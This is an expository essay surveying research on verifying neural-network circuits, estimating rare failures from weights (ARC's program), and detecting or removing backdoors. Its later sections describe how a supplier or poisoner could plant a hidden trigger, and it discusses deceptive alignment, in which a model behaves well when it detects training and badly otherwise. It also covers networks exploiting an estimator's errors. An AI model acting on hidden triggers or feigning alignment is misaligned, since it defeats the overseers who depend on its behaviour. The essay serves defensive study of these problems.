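Practical verifiers avoid most of these patterns by calculating bounds. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) and the network outputs their difference, which is always zero. If x is between 0 and 1, each neuron's output is too, so a verifier that tracks only ranges gives bounds of −1 and 1 on the difference. Cutting the region into ten equal pieces narrows these to −0.1 and 0.1. A better verifier tracks how each neuron's output depends on x, and so finds that the two cancel. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these better bounds with systematic splitting. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) reports that such tools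 now handle networks with about a million parameters, but that transformers, the type of network behind language models, remain a major challenge.

Hadad and colleagues used this verifier to certify circuits. They combined the network and the circuit into one larger network, with the same input going to both. The verifier then checked that the two outputs differed by no more than a set tolerance for every input in the region.

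They also want the circuit to be small, and they use a toy network to distinguish four meanings of "minimal". The network has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components: v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ each output x₁, v₄ and v₅ each output x₁ XOR x₂ (1 if exactly one of the bits is 1), and v₆ always outputs 0. The network XORs all six outputs, so the identical pairs cancel and the result is x₂. A circuit is faithful if the XOR of its own components' outputs is x₂ for every input.

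| Kind of circuit | What breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any one component or any group | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | The same, and no faithful circuit is smaller | v₁ |

The full set of six is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ breaks it, but v₆ contributes nothing. In the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃, removing v₂ leaves a stray x₁ that v₃ no longer cancels. Removing v₂ and v₃ together does no harm, so the circuit is only locally minimal. Components v₂ and v₄ combine to x₁ XOR x₁ XOR x₂ = x₂, and neither works alone, but v₁ does the same job by itself. (Hadad and colleagues give v₁ to v₅ as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. In fact, removing any one of the five breaks it, so it is locally minimal too.)

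Here, a greedy search that tries to remove each component in turn always removes v₆, whatever the order, and then stops at five components when one would be enough. This can't happen if the test for faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, because the search then always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues proved that their test is monotonic if it lets the components outside the circuit take any values they could have for inputs in the region, and if every combination of those values can occur. The last condition is demanding because it fails whenever two neurons always have the same nonzero activity.

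Their experiments compared two greedy searches for circuits in small vision networks. One tested faithfulness on three sample images, and the other used the verifier to certify it for every image within a small distance of those three. "Robust" in the table is the share of sample-based circuits that were also faithful throughout that region. For the certified circuits, the share is 100% by construction.

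| Task | Parts in the network | Sample-based circuit | Robust | Certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

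Certified circuits had on average only one to three more parts than the sample-based ones, but took thousands of times longer to find. The sample-based ones took under a second. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, which is small even by the standards of verification. Certification also doesn't ensure that a circuit is much simpler than the network. When Hadad and colleagues instead let the activity outside the circuit vary over everything the region allows, the certified CIFAR-10 circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters.

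*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that works for larger networks because it requires no verifier. The method runs an existing circuit-finding method many times, each time on a random part of the example data, and keeps the components that are selected consistently. In one setting, each example has a 90% chance of being left out of a run, and a component must appear in more than 95% of runs to be included. Adding, removing or replacing up to five examples then can't change the decision to include it, except with a small probability of error. On the language model GPT-2 and several image models, the resulting circuits were smaller and often more accurate on unfamiliar data. However, the guarantee covers only the circuit's stability, so a circuit-finding method that made the same mistake every time would still pass.

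### Many explanations fit one network

The toy network has five subset-minimal circuits: v₁ alone, and each pair that combines v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. They compute the same function in different ways. To test whether this also happens in trained networks, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR and checked every possible circuit in it.

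In one experiment, researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activity. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

Some researchers instead propose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested two such algorithms with interventions. They changed the activity that supposedly stood for an intermediate step and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to parts of the network.

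Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

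Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter if an explanation only has to predict what the network does or help people control it. It matters more to a developer who wants to remove a behaviour, because another circuit may still produce it after the first is gone. The developer would need what Adolfi and colleagues call a necessary circuit, a set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit. In the toy network, the smallest such set has three components, for example v₁, v₂ and v₃. Finding one is NP-hard in general.

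### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a way to grade explanations without assuming that only one is correct. Running a model on every input proves how accurate it is. If we understand how the model works, we should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less computation.

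Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average. A transformer gives each number it reads a weight, called attention. These models gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copied whatever they attended to. If the other three numbers are all five below the largest, the largest gets over 99% of the attention. If they are all one below it, the largest gets only 53%, so it is harder to prove that a model is right when the numbers are close.

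One proof uses only part of this mechanism. It shows that if a model is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original input. For the input (50, 20, 31, 7), the simpler inputs include (50, 20, 20, 7) and (50, 31, 31, 7). Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism and assume that whatever the mechanism leaves unexplained does as much harm as possible.

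| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The guarantee was also tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. This suggests that proofs can be used to measure how good an explanation is. But the shortest proofs still lost 30 percentage points or more, even though a model that attends to large numbers and copies them is about as easy to understand as a transformer gets.

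The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. Every simplification of the model leaves a small error. If a hundred errors of 0.01 all have the same sign, they add up to 1, but with random signs they typically come to about 0.1. A proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless it can show that the errors cancel, and there may be no short explanation of why they do. In one attempt, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of the typical case, calculated from the weights.

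Later work extended the approach to other tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) gives a new explanation of networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as rearrangements of five objects. This explanation led to shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier ones, so the grading method could be used to distinguish rival explanations. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains, with a formal proof, how the ReLU layer works in a famous example, a network that does clock arithmetic. Earlier researchers had described the functions this layer computes but not how it computes them.

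People had to devise each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to automate the work in principle, using a crosscoder, which describes the activity in all of a network's layers with one set of features. The paper tests this method on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The method gives meaningful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model, because each layer can magnify the errors of the one before. If ten layers could each triple an error, the bound would grow by a factor of 59,049.

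Error also arises because several features usually affect a neuron at once, while the proof keeps only the largest. In a standard crosscoder, the largest feature accounts for about 30% of the features' total effect on a neuron. Adding a penalty during training raised this share to 60%, and the crosscoder still described the network's activity almost as accurately.

### Are trained networks really this hard?

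These worst-case proofs use artificial networks that encode problems about graphs or logical formulas, which nobody trains a network to do. Engineers in other fields routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems. Trained networks might have some regular structure that makes their circuits easy to find.

*MechRL* (2026) describes an agent that learned to find circuits by removing connections from a network. After training on twelve behaviours, it found faithful circuits for new ones without a fresh search, which is some evidence that different behaviours have related circuits. But the agent's reward came from experiments on the network, and these can't certify that a circuit is the smallest or that it works on every input, which are the properties the theorems show are hard to obtain.

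Adolfi and colleagues reply that worst-case analysis is the right place to start when we know so little about the structure of trained networks. They add that the evidence so far is against a helpful structure, because different methods often find different circuits for the same behaviour, and many of these circuits are unfaithful. I find this only partly convincing. Methods could also disagree because a network can have many valid circuits, as Méloux and colleagues found, and a valid circuit might be easy to find in a network that has thousands of them.

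More practically, they argue that researchers should identify any helpful structure and design algorithms that use it. Simas did this with the digit classifier, where knowing that the model was a decision tree made it feasible to check 4.3 billion inputs. Adolfi and colleagues found a similar case for networks. Checking whether an output survives the removal of any few neurons from a suspect group is coNP-complete, but for a single input the difficulty depends only on the size of the group. A group of 20 neurons gives about a million combinations to try.

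The objection is weakest when somebody has a reason to make a network hard to explain. A dishonest supplier who wants to hide an overdose rule can choose weights that build in one of the puzzles that ordinary training would never produce.

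## Can rare failures be predicted from the weights instead of from samples?

The hospital's 10,000 clean trials could not rule out an overdose rate of 3 in 10,000 or less. By the same calculation, it takes about 3 million clean trials to rule out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, and 3 billion for one in a billion. If one trial ends in an overdose, ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 4.7 million trials instead.

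Measuring a small rate takes even more trials than ruling out a larger one. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* uses the example of a lock that opens on a single combination. If there are a million combinations, guessing without any trials that the chance of opening the lock is zero is off by one in a million, a squared error of 10⁻¹². Trying N random combinations and reporting the share that worked gives an average squared error of about 10⁻⁶/N, which is worse than the blind guess until N passes a million. Getting within about 10% of the true rate takes 100 million tries.

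Training has the same problem. If no overdose occurs in any of the examples a program trains on, nothing in training discourages overdoses.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, wants to calculate the rates of rare failures from a network's weights. A proof could do this in principle, but the short proofs that Gross and colleagues tried gave weak guarantees because they had to allow for the worst case. The Center therefore looks for estimates that are usually close but not guaranteed to be close for every network.

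### Presuming independence

Suppose an alarm sounds when a patient meets two rules. The first rule requires conditions a and b, the second requires a and c, and each condition holds independently with probability 1/2. Each rule therefore applies to a quarter of patients. If we know only these two rates, we can multiply them and estimate that the alarm sounds for 1/16 of patients. If we then notice that both rules use condition a, we revise the estimate to 1/8, because the alarm sounds whenever a, b and c all hold.

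This is a small heuristic argument. It treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason they aren't, and it is revised when someone finds one. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out to make such reasoning as exact as proof. Later arguments can overturn a heuristic estimate, but how much they are likely to change it depends on the problem. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits, so the presumption of independence gives a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance that all of them are zero. Arguments for corrections of about that size are easy to find, but an argument that changed the estimate by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in code-breaking.

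The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how many samples could be saved by predicting failures from the weights. Suppose a program that detects catastrophes raises an alarm only if three tests are all positive, and each is positive for one input in a million. If the tests are independent, the chance of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing one alarm would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but a million samples for each test are enough to estimate that chance roughly. If the three tests respond to the same inputs, though, the chance is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the method finds structure such as this overlap.

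### Doing at least as well as sampling

The Center's standard for a good estimate is the matching sampling principle, which it believes but has not proved. Take any type of network, and split its input into a context c and a remainder x. The principle claims that there is one estimator for this type of network and, for any particular weights, an explanation at most a constant factor longer than the weights. For every ε, the estimator uses the weights, the explanation and c to estimate the network's average output over random x, under three conditions:

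- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of the output. This is the error from averaging 1/ε² samples.
- It is mechanistic, which means that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

The contexts are there to prevent a trick. Without them, the explanation could just be the answer.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes it as never assuming that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. Suppose the structure found so far suggests that a network with n-bit inputs outputs 0 on average, but it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tried. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ because it still uses 0 for the inputs it hasn't checked. That estimate would be badly wrong for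 a network that always outputs 1, but the Center expects such a network to have a short explanation, and with that explanation the estimator would give 1 too.

Another example shows why a mechanistic estimator might match sampling. A circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, although a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Suppose the explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter. The estimator can then run all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. If it has time for only 512, it can assume that half of the rest output 1. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. This improvement is modest, which is why the Center aims only to match sampling in general.

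For rare failures, however, matching sampling is very easy. With a budget of a million runs and a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸, an estimator that always outputs zero has a smaller squared error than sampling. The principle doesn't imply that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, but the Center hopes it will, because trained networks have so much structure to exploit.

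### A neuron by hand

Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs are independent and each follow the standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The weighted sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ is also Gaussian, with variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation 5. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, so the mean output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.995.

Monte Carlo sampling would estimate this value by drawing random inputs and averaging the outputs. The output has a variance of 25/2 − 25/(2π), or about 8.52, so the standard error of an average of N draws is √(8.52/N). Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 85,000 draws, and reducing it to 0.001 takes 8.5 million.

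A second layer makes the calculation harder. Suppose a second neuron has weights 4 and −3, the two neurons output a and b, and a third neuron computes ReLU(a − b). Since 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, a and b are independent, and a − b has mean 0 and variance 17.04. Treating a − b as Gaussian gives a mean output of √17.04/√(2π), or about 1.647, which is 17% higher than the true mean of 5/(2√π), or about 1.410. But a − b isn't Gaussian, since it is exactly zero for a quarter of inputs.

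Cumulants describe departures of this kind. The first cumulant of a quantity is its mean, the second is its variance, and all the higher ones are zero for a Gaussian. The third cumulant of a − b is zero, but the fourth is not, and a standard correction for it lowers the estimate to 1.564, which is still 11% too high. The corrections are much smaller in a wide network, because each neuron adds up hundreds of outputs and a sum of many nearly independent quantities is close to Gaussian.

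### Wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to whole multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. Its algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, and ends with the mean output, without running any input through the network. It tracks cumulants up to some order K, including joint ones such as the covariance of two neurons, and replaces each activation function with polynomials suited to a Gaussian input.

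Much of the difficulty for Wu and colleagues was deciding which terms they could drop. In a network of width n, the covariance of two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so its higher powers soon become negligible. A neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink with width, so they separately handle terms in which the same neuron repeats. When they left out this step and a related correction, the error stopped falling as networks got wider.

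The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. For these networks, the algorithm reaches an average squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², if ε² is at most of order 1/n². Monte Carlo takes time of order n²/ε², since each run multiplies by n × n weight matrices. The algorithm is faster by a factor of n, apart from constants that get worse with depth. It estimates the output of one particular network, but its error is guaranteed only on average over random weights, so it could still be badly wrong about an unusual network.

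ReLU is not a polynomial, so Wu and colleagues tested it by experiment. They used networks up to 256 neurons wide and treated the average of about 17 billion samples as the true answer. At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm outperformed Monte Carlo by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than Monte Carlo once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, nobody has seriously optimised it for real hardware.

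To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the average became a small probability. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require, the algorithm estimated probabilities near 1.8 in a million with a typical error of under 30%. Sampling would need over 6 million runs to match that accuracy. The algorithm beat sampling and three other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

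The Alignment Research Center's methods still break down as networks get deeper, according to its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), which offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones. The Center expects the best algorithm to avoid sampling entirely. The second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), weighted an estimate from covariances 75% and Monte Carlo sampling 25%, and reports that the blend did better than either. We should expect this if the two make unrelated errors. For example, if sampling has three times the squared error of the covariance estimate, these weights are the best possible and give a squared error a quarter lower than the covariance estimate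 alone. The result suggests that sampling is still useful at this depth, though a single entry doesn't refute the Center's prediction.

### What training changes

Training can create structure that low-order cumulants miss. Let a and b be independent fair coin tosses, and let a third bit be a XOR b. Any two of the three bits are independent, so an estimator that uses only pairwise statistics puts the chance that all three are 1 at 1/8. The true chance is 0, because the third bit is 0 whenever a and b are both 1. Twenty bits can be related in the same way, so that any nineteen are independent but all twenty together are not. A layer of 256 neurons has about 3 × 10²⁹ groups of twenty, which is too many to check. A random network is unlikely to contain a strong dependence of this kind, but training may build one if it is useful.

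The Alignment Research Center therefore wants the estimator to receive advice about which high-order connections to track. According to a second version of the matching sampling principle, this advice can always be found: for every training procedure, there is an explaining procedure that watches training, takes about as long, and produces an explanation good enough to serve as the advice. The Center considers the resulting doubling of training compute a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

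The Alignment Research Center calls random networks part of the "base case", by analogy with a proof by induction. Nobody has worked out the "inductive step", which would update the advice after each adjustment of the weights. One idea is to describe a trained network as a random draw from a more structured distribution of weights, but the Center doubts that this works as stated. A network might first scramble its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and the structure of the scrambled result would then matter more than the structure of the weights. In 2025 the Center also reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer.

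### A conjecture about coincidences

All this assumes that there is an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect there to be an explanation. Eric Neyman formalized this idea in 2025 in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

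The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are built from gates whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit and an explanation π, such that:

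- For every C with property P, there is an explanation of polynomial length that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no explanation makes V accept.

A circuit that behaved randomly would have property P only by an extraordinary coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none does is about e^(−2ⁿ), which is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. Some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

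If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists and the Center think is false. Every true statement like "no patient gets an overdose" would then have a short certificate. The 99% requirement is weaker because it lets V accept any circuit whose structure makes P plausible. For instance, if a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and otherwise looks random, P holds with a probability of about 37%. V can accept all such circuits, including the ones without P, because they are rare among random circuits.

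Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation of the computational no-coincidence conjecture by early December 2026. Neyman thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, given an extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version for random neural networks, where the coincidence is that none of a set of inputs gives an all-negative output. This version requires networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson show that deep, wide random networks have this property exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero over standard Gaussian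 inputs. ReLU's mean is 1/√(2π), so it qualifies only after we subtract that constant.

Dunbar and Aaronson don't take a position on whether the conjecture is true. They would regard its truth as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect them in AI models too.

Many theoretical computer scientists think the computational no-coincidence conjecture is false, according to a reply by the Center's researchers in the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*. One critic argued that some true statements have no shorter explanation than a check of every case, and that some short theorems have only astronomically long proofs. The researchers replied that an explanation needn't be a proof, and that they want explanations only for coincidences so unlikely that chance wouldn't be expected to produce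 even one among all the candidates. If 10 bits are enough to specify a case, there are 1,024 cases, and about ten of them will have any given property with a 1% chance, so those ten need no explanation. The critic answered that any formal language for explanations will also have blind spots. The researchers also reported that when small circuits had property P, the reason was immediately obvious, but this is weak evidence about large circuits.

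### From an estimate to a training signal

Winer describes how the Center hopes to use these methods. Its researchers would watch for structure entering the weights during training and turn it into advice for the estimator. The estimator would combine this advice with a description of the inputs to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Training would then adjust the weights to lower that probability, even if no catastrophic output had ever occurred. Wu and colleagues tried the last step on a small scale by training a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide, using only calculated errors. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

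The plan needs estimators for many kinds of network, but so far the Center has good ones only for random networks and a few similar problems. The plan also needs tools that detect structure during training and a way to handle real inputs, such as the messages people send to a chatbot. Nobody has a formula for these inputs, only a large collection of examples, and a mechanistic estimator isn't supposed to assume that unseen inputs resemble those examples.

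The fourth ingredient is a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which can be slow to compute. One critic in the same discussion thought that the hard part of alignment was writing this definition and foreseeing inputs that no dataset contains. The critic's example was a chatbot that flatters young people's questionable ideas, where no single reply is a catastrophe. The critic also suspected that most of a language model's success comes from a vast store of memorised facts, so a full explanation might amount to a compressed table of them that reveals little about danger. The researchers agreed that an explanation would have to include such facts. Winer lists an optional fifth ingredient, a way to tell whether an output looks good for the right reasons.

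Training a network against an estimate also rewards it for exploiting the estimate's errors, just as training debaters to win rewards them for exploiting the judge's mistakes. If the estimator underrates some kinds of failure, lowering the estimate may move the network towards them. Winer recognises that the estimator must withstand this. The matching sampling principle would help only if its explaining procedure still worked for a training procedure that uses the estimates.

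The estimator also doesn't have to check the advice it receives. The Center considers this acceptable because the advice would come from a trusted procedure that monitored the training. Wu and colleagues expect that trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary will both probably require a record of how the weights were produced. A hospital that buys a finished dosing program may get only the weights, without that record.

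## Can hidden behaviour be found or removed?

The Alignment Research Center hopes to predict failures that arise by accident in training, but a dishonest supplier could also plant a failure. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only on special inputs, called triggers. For example, the dosing program might recommend the right dose for everyone except patients whose sixty facts match a rule that only the supplier knows.

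The hospital could respond in four ways. It could try to detect that the program has a backdoor. It could try to recognise a patient who matches the trigger when that patient arrives. It could try to reconstruct the supplier's rule, which would let it block every trigger in advance. Or it could correct the program's answers without learning whether there was a backdoor.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours cannot be detected by any efficient method, even one with access to the full weights. Theorists have therefore looked for extra knowledge that would help a defender, such as the form of the correct answers or how the backdoor got into the program.

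### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from a known class, such as all programs that add up points and compare the total with a threshold. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker next chooses a second function f* from the same class, which must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and must say which pair it is. The class is defendable if the defender can nearly always answer correctly.

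The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, f and f* could swap roles, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original.

The defender runs the function she received on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from the results, and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a 20% chance of including one on which f and f* differ, so the new function usually resembles f even if she received f*. She repeats this with many fresh samples and takes the majority result.

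The defender's success depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label "yes" or "no" in every possible combination. The VC dimension is 61 for programs that add up points for sixty yes-or-no facts. If the backdoor changes the program's answer on at most one input in a million, each sample can have 200,000 inputs, and the defender is wrong in at most about 0.1% of games. If it changes the answer on one in a thousand, each sample can have only 200 inputs, and the guaranteed success rate is no better than guessing.

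In general, the defender can nearly always win if ε is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension, and not otherwise. So a rarer trigger is easier to recognise when it arrives, but harder to find by testing. The VC dimension of a neural network is at least roughly its number of weights, so for the defender to win with a billion weights, the backdoor must change far fewer than one input in a billion. A backdoor that causes an overdose for only one combination of the sixty facts would be rare enough.

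However, the general strategy takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can PAC-learn the class, the defender can use it to finish in polynomial time. But at least some artificial classes are efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. In one such class, any two functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose, but no efficient algorithm can learn the class. The UK AI Security Institute lists finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable as a central open problem. Christiano and colleagues suggest Boolean formulas as a candidate.

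Defence can also be much faster than learning. Suppose the original program is a decision tree with 1,000 end points, and the backdoored tree differs from it for exactly one of the 2⁶⁰ possible patients. For that patient, suppose the original tree reaches its decision after j questions and the backdoored tree after k. Anyone who gives the same answers to those j + k questions also gets different results from the two trees, and only one patient does, so j + k must be at least 60. But the original tree needs 30 or more questions for fewer than one random patient in a million, because it has at most 1,000 paths of that length and each fits at most one patient in 2³⁰. The backdoored tree therefore almost certainly needs more than 30 questions for the trigger, so the defender can flag every patient for whom the program needs 30 or more.

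This defence assumes that all combinations of facts are equally likely, which is not true of real patients. Christiano and colleagues find it promising because it is mechanistic, meaning that it uses how the program reached its answer and doesn't run the program on any other input. They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when its input contains cues that it is in training and badly otherwise. In deceptive alignment, nobody draws the trigger at random, and the learning process that a defender would rely on may have caused the problem. A mechanistic defence might still work if it could identify the part of the model that detects training, but there are few examples of such defences so far.

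A developer who suspects deceptive alignment also has the full record of training, which the defender in the game lacks. Interpretability might help too. The Institute points out that most encryption needs large circuits, and asks whether the hardness results would still hold if we could describe a network as a small circuit that calls simpler functions we don't fully understand.

### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

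*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of removing backdoors without detecting them. It compares the method to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The method, random self-reduction, replaces a question that the attacker may have planned for with several random ones.

Suppose the correct dose in milligrams is 5 + 2w + 3k, where w and k are scores from 0 to 10 for weight and kidney function. The hospital doesn't know this formula, but it knows that the dose is a linear function of the two scores. A patient with w = 4 and k = 6 should get 31 mg, but the backdoored program recommends 90 mg. The hospital instead asks the program about two random patients whose scores lie on a straight line with this patient's, such as (6, 5) and (8, 4). The program recommends 32 mg and 33 mg. The dose rises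 by 1 mg per step along the line, so one step back from 32 mg gives the correct dose of 31 mg.

If the program is wrong for 1% of patients, the chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is at most 2%. The hospital can repeat the procedure nine times with different lines and take the median. The result is then wrong only if at least five of the nine runs fail, and the chance of that is less than one in two million. The attacker can't prevent this even by planning for it, because each of the two patients, taken alone, is uniformly random. To corrupt enough answers, the attacker would have to make the program wrong so often that an ordinary accuracy test would reveal it.

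A better-known method, randomised smoothing, averages the program's answers for inputs close to the suspicious one. It doesn't stop backdoors, because an attacker can corrupt the answers for all of those inputs while hardly affecting overall accuracy.

Random self-reduction becomes less precise as the number of scores grows. In a sixty-dimensional ball, only a 2⁻⁶⁰ share of the volume is within half the radius of the centre, so nearly all random points are far from it. Extrapolating from them back to the centre magnifies small errors. With sixty scores, the basic theorem guarantees a dose within 1 mg of the correct one only if the program is within 1/1,200 mg for nearly all patients. An attacker can also choose where the answer falls inside that 1 mg margin. Goldwasser and colleagues' improved version removes this bias and magnifies errors somewhat less, but it needs some correctly labelled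 examples and assumes that the noise in them is harmless.

The method is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new program. A linear rule for sixty scores has 61 unknown coefficients, so a hospital with a few hundred reliable records could fit a new one. A cubic rule has 39,711, while random self-reduction needs only four queries to the program per run and no records. But the error can then grow by a factor on the order of (60 × 3²)³, or about 160 million, so the program would already have to be almost perfectly precise.

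For some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees, Goldwasser and colleagues can produce an entire clean model. They use the suspect program only to find which combinations of input features matter, then use trustworthy examples to estimate how much each combination matters. The clean model is practically the same whatever backdoor the attacker chose.

This requires no trust in the program beyond its average accuracy, which the hospital can measure. But the hospital must know what kind of function the correct answers follow. That is plausible for some dosing rules, but nobody knows of a comparable structure for a chatbot's correct replies. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

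### Relearning a rule from poisoned labels

An attacker who can't change a model's weights directly may still be able to slip examples into its training data, which is known as poisoning. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the attacker installs a trigger rule only through the labels of these examples, a defender can reconstruct the rule with no more labelled examples than the attacker used.

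To prove this, let V be the secret rule that labels each input as a trigger or not. The attacker labels m examples using V, and the training procedure turns them into a backdoored model. Anyone can then predict V's label for a new input by running the model and checking whether the bad behaviour appears. The training procedure is therefore an algorithm for learning V from m examples, and a defender with m labelled examples of her own can run it. If the attacker's model misbehaves on 95% of triggers and 2% of other inputs, the defender should expect her copy to have about the same error rates.

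So if no efficient algorithm can learn V, the attacker can't install V by poisoning. A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is in the prompt, the defender can read it. Otherwise, the key can have influenced the weights only through the labels, and the proof still applies.

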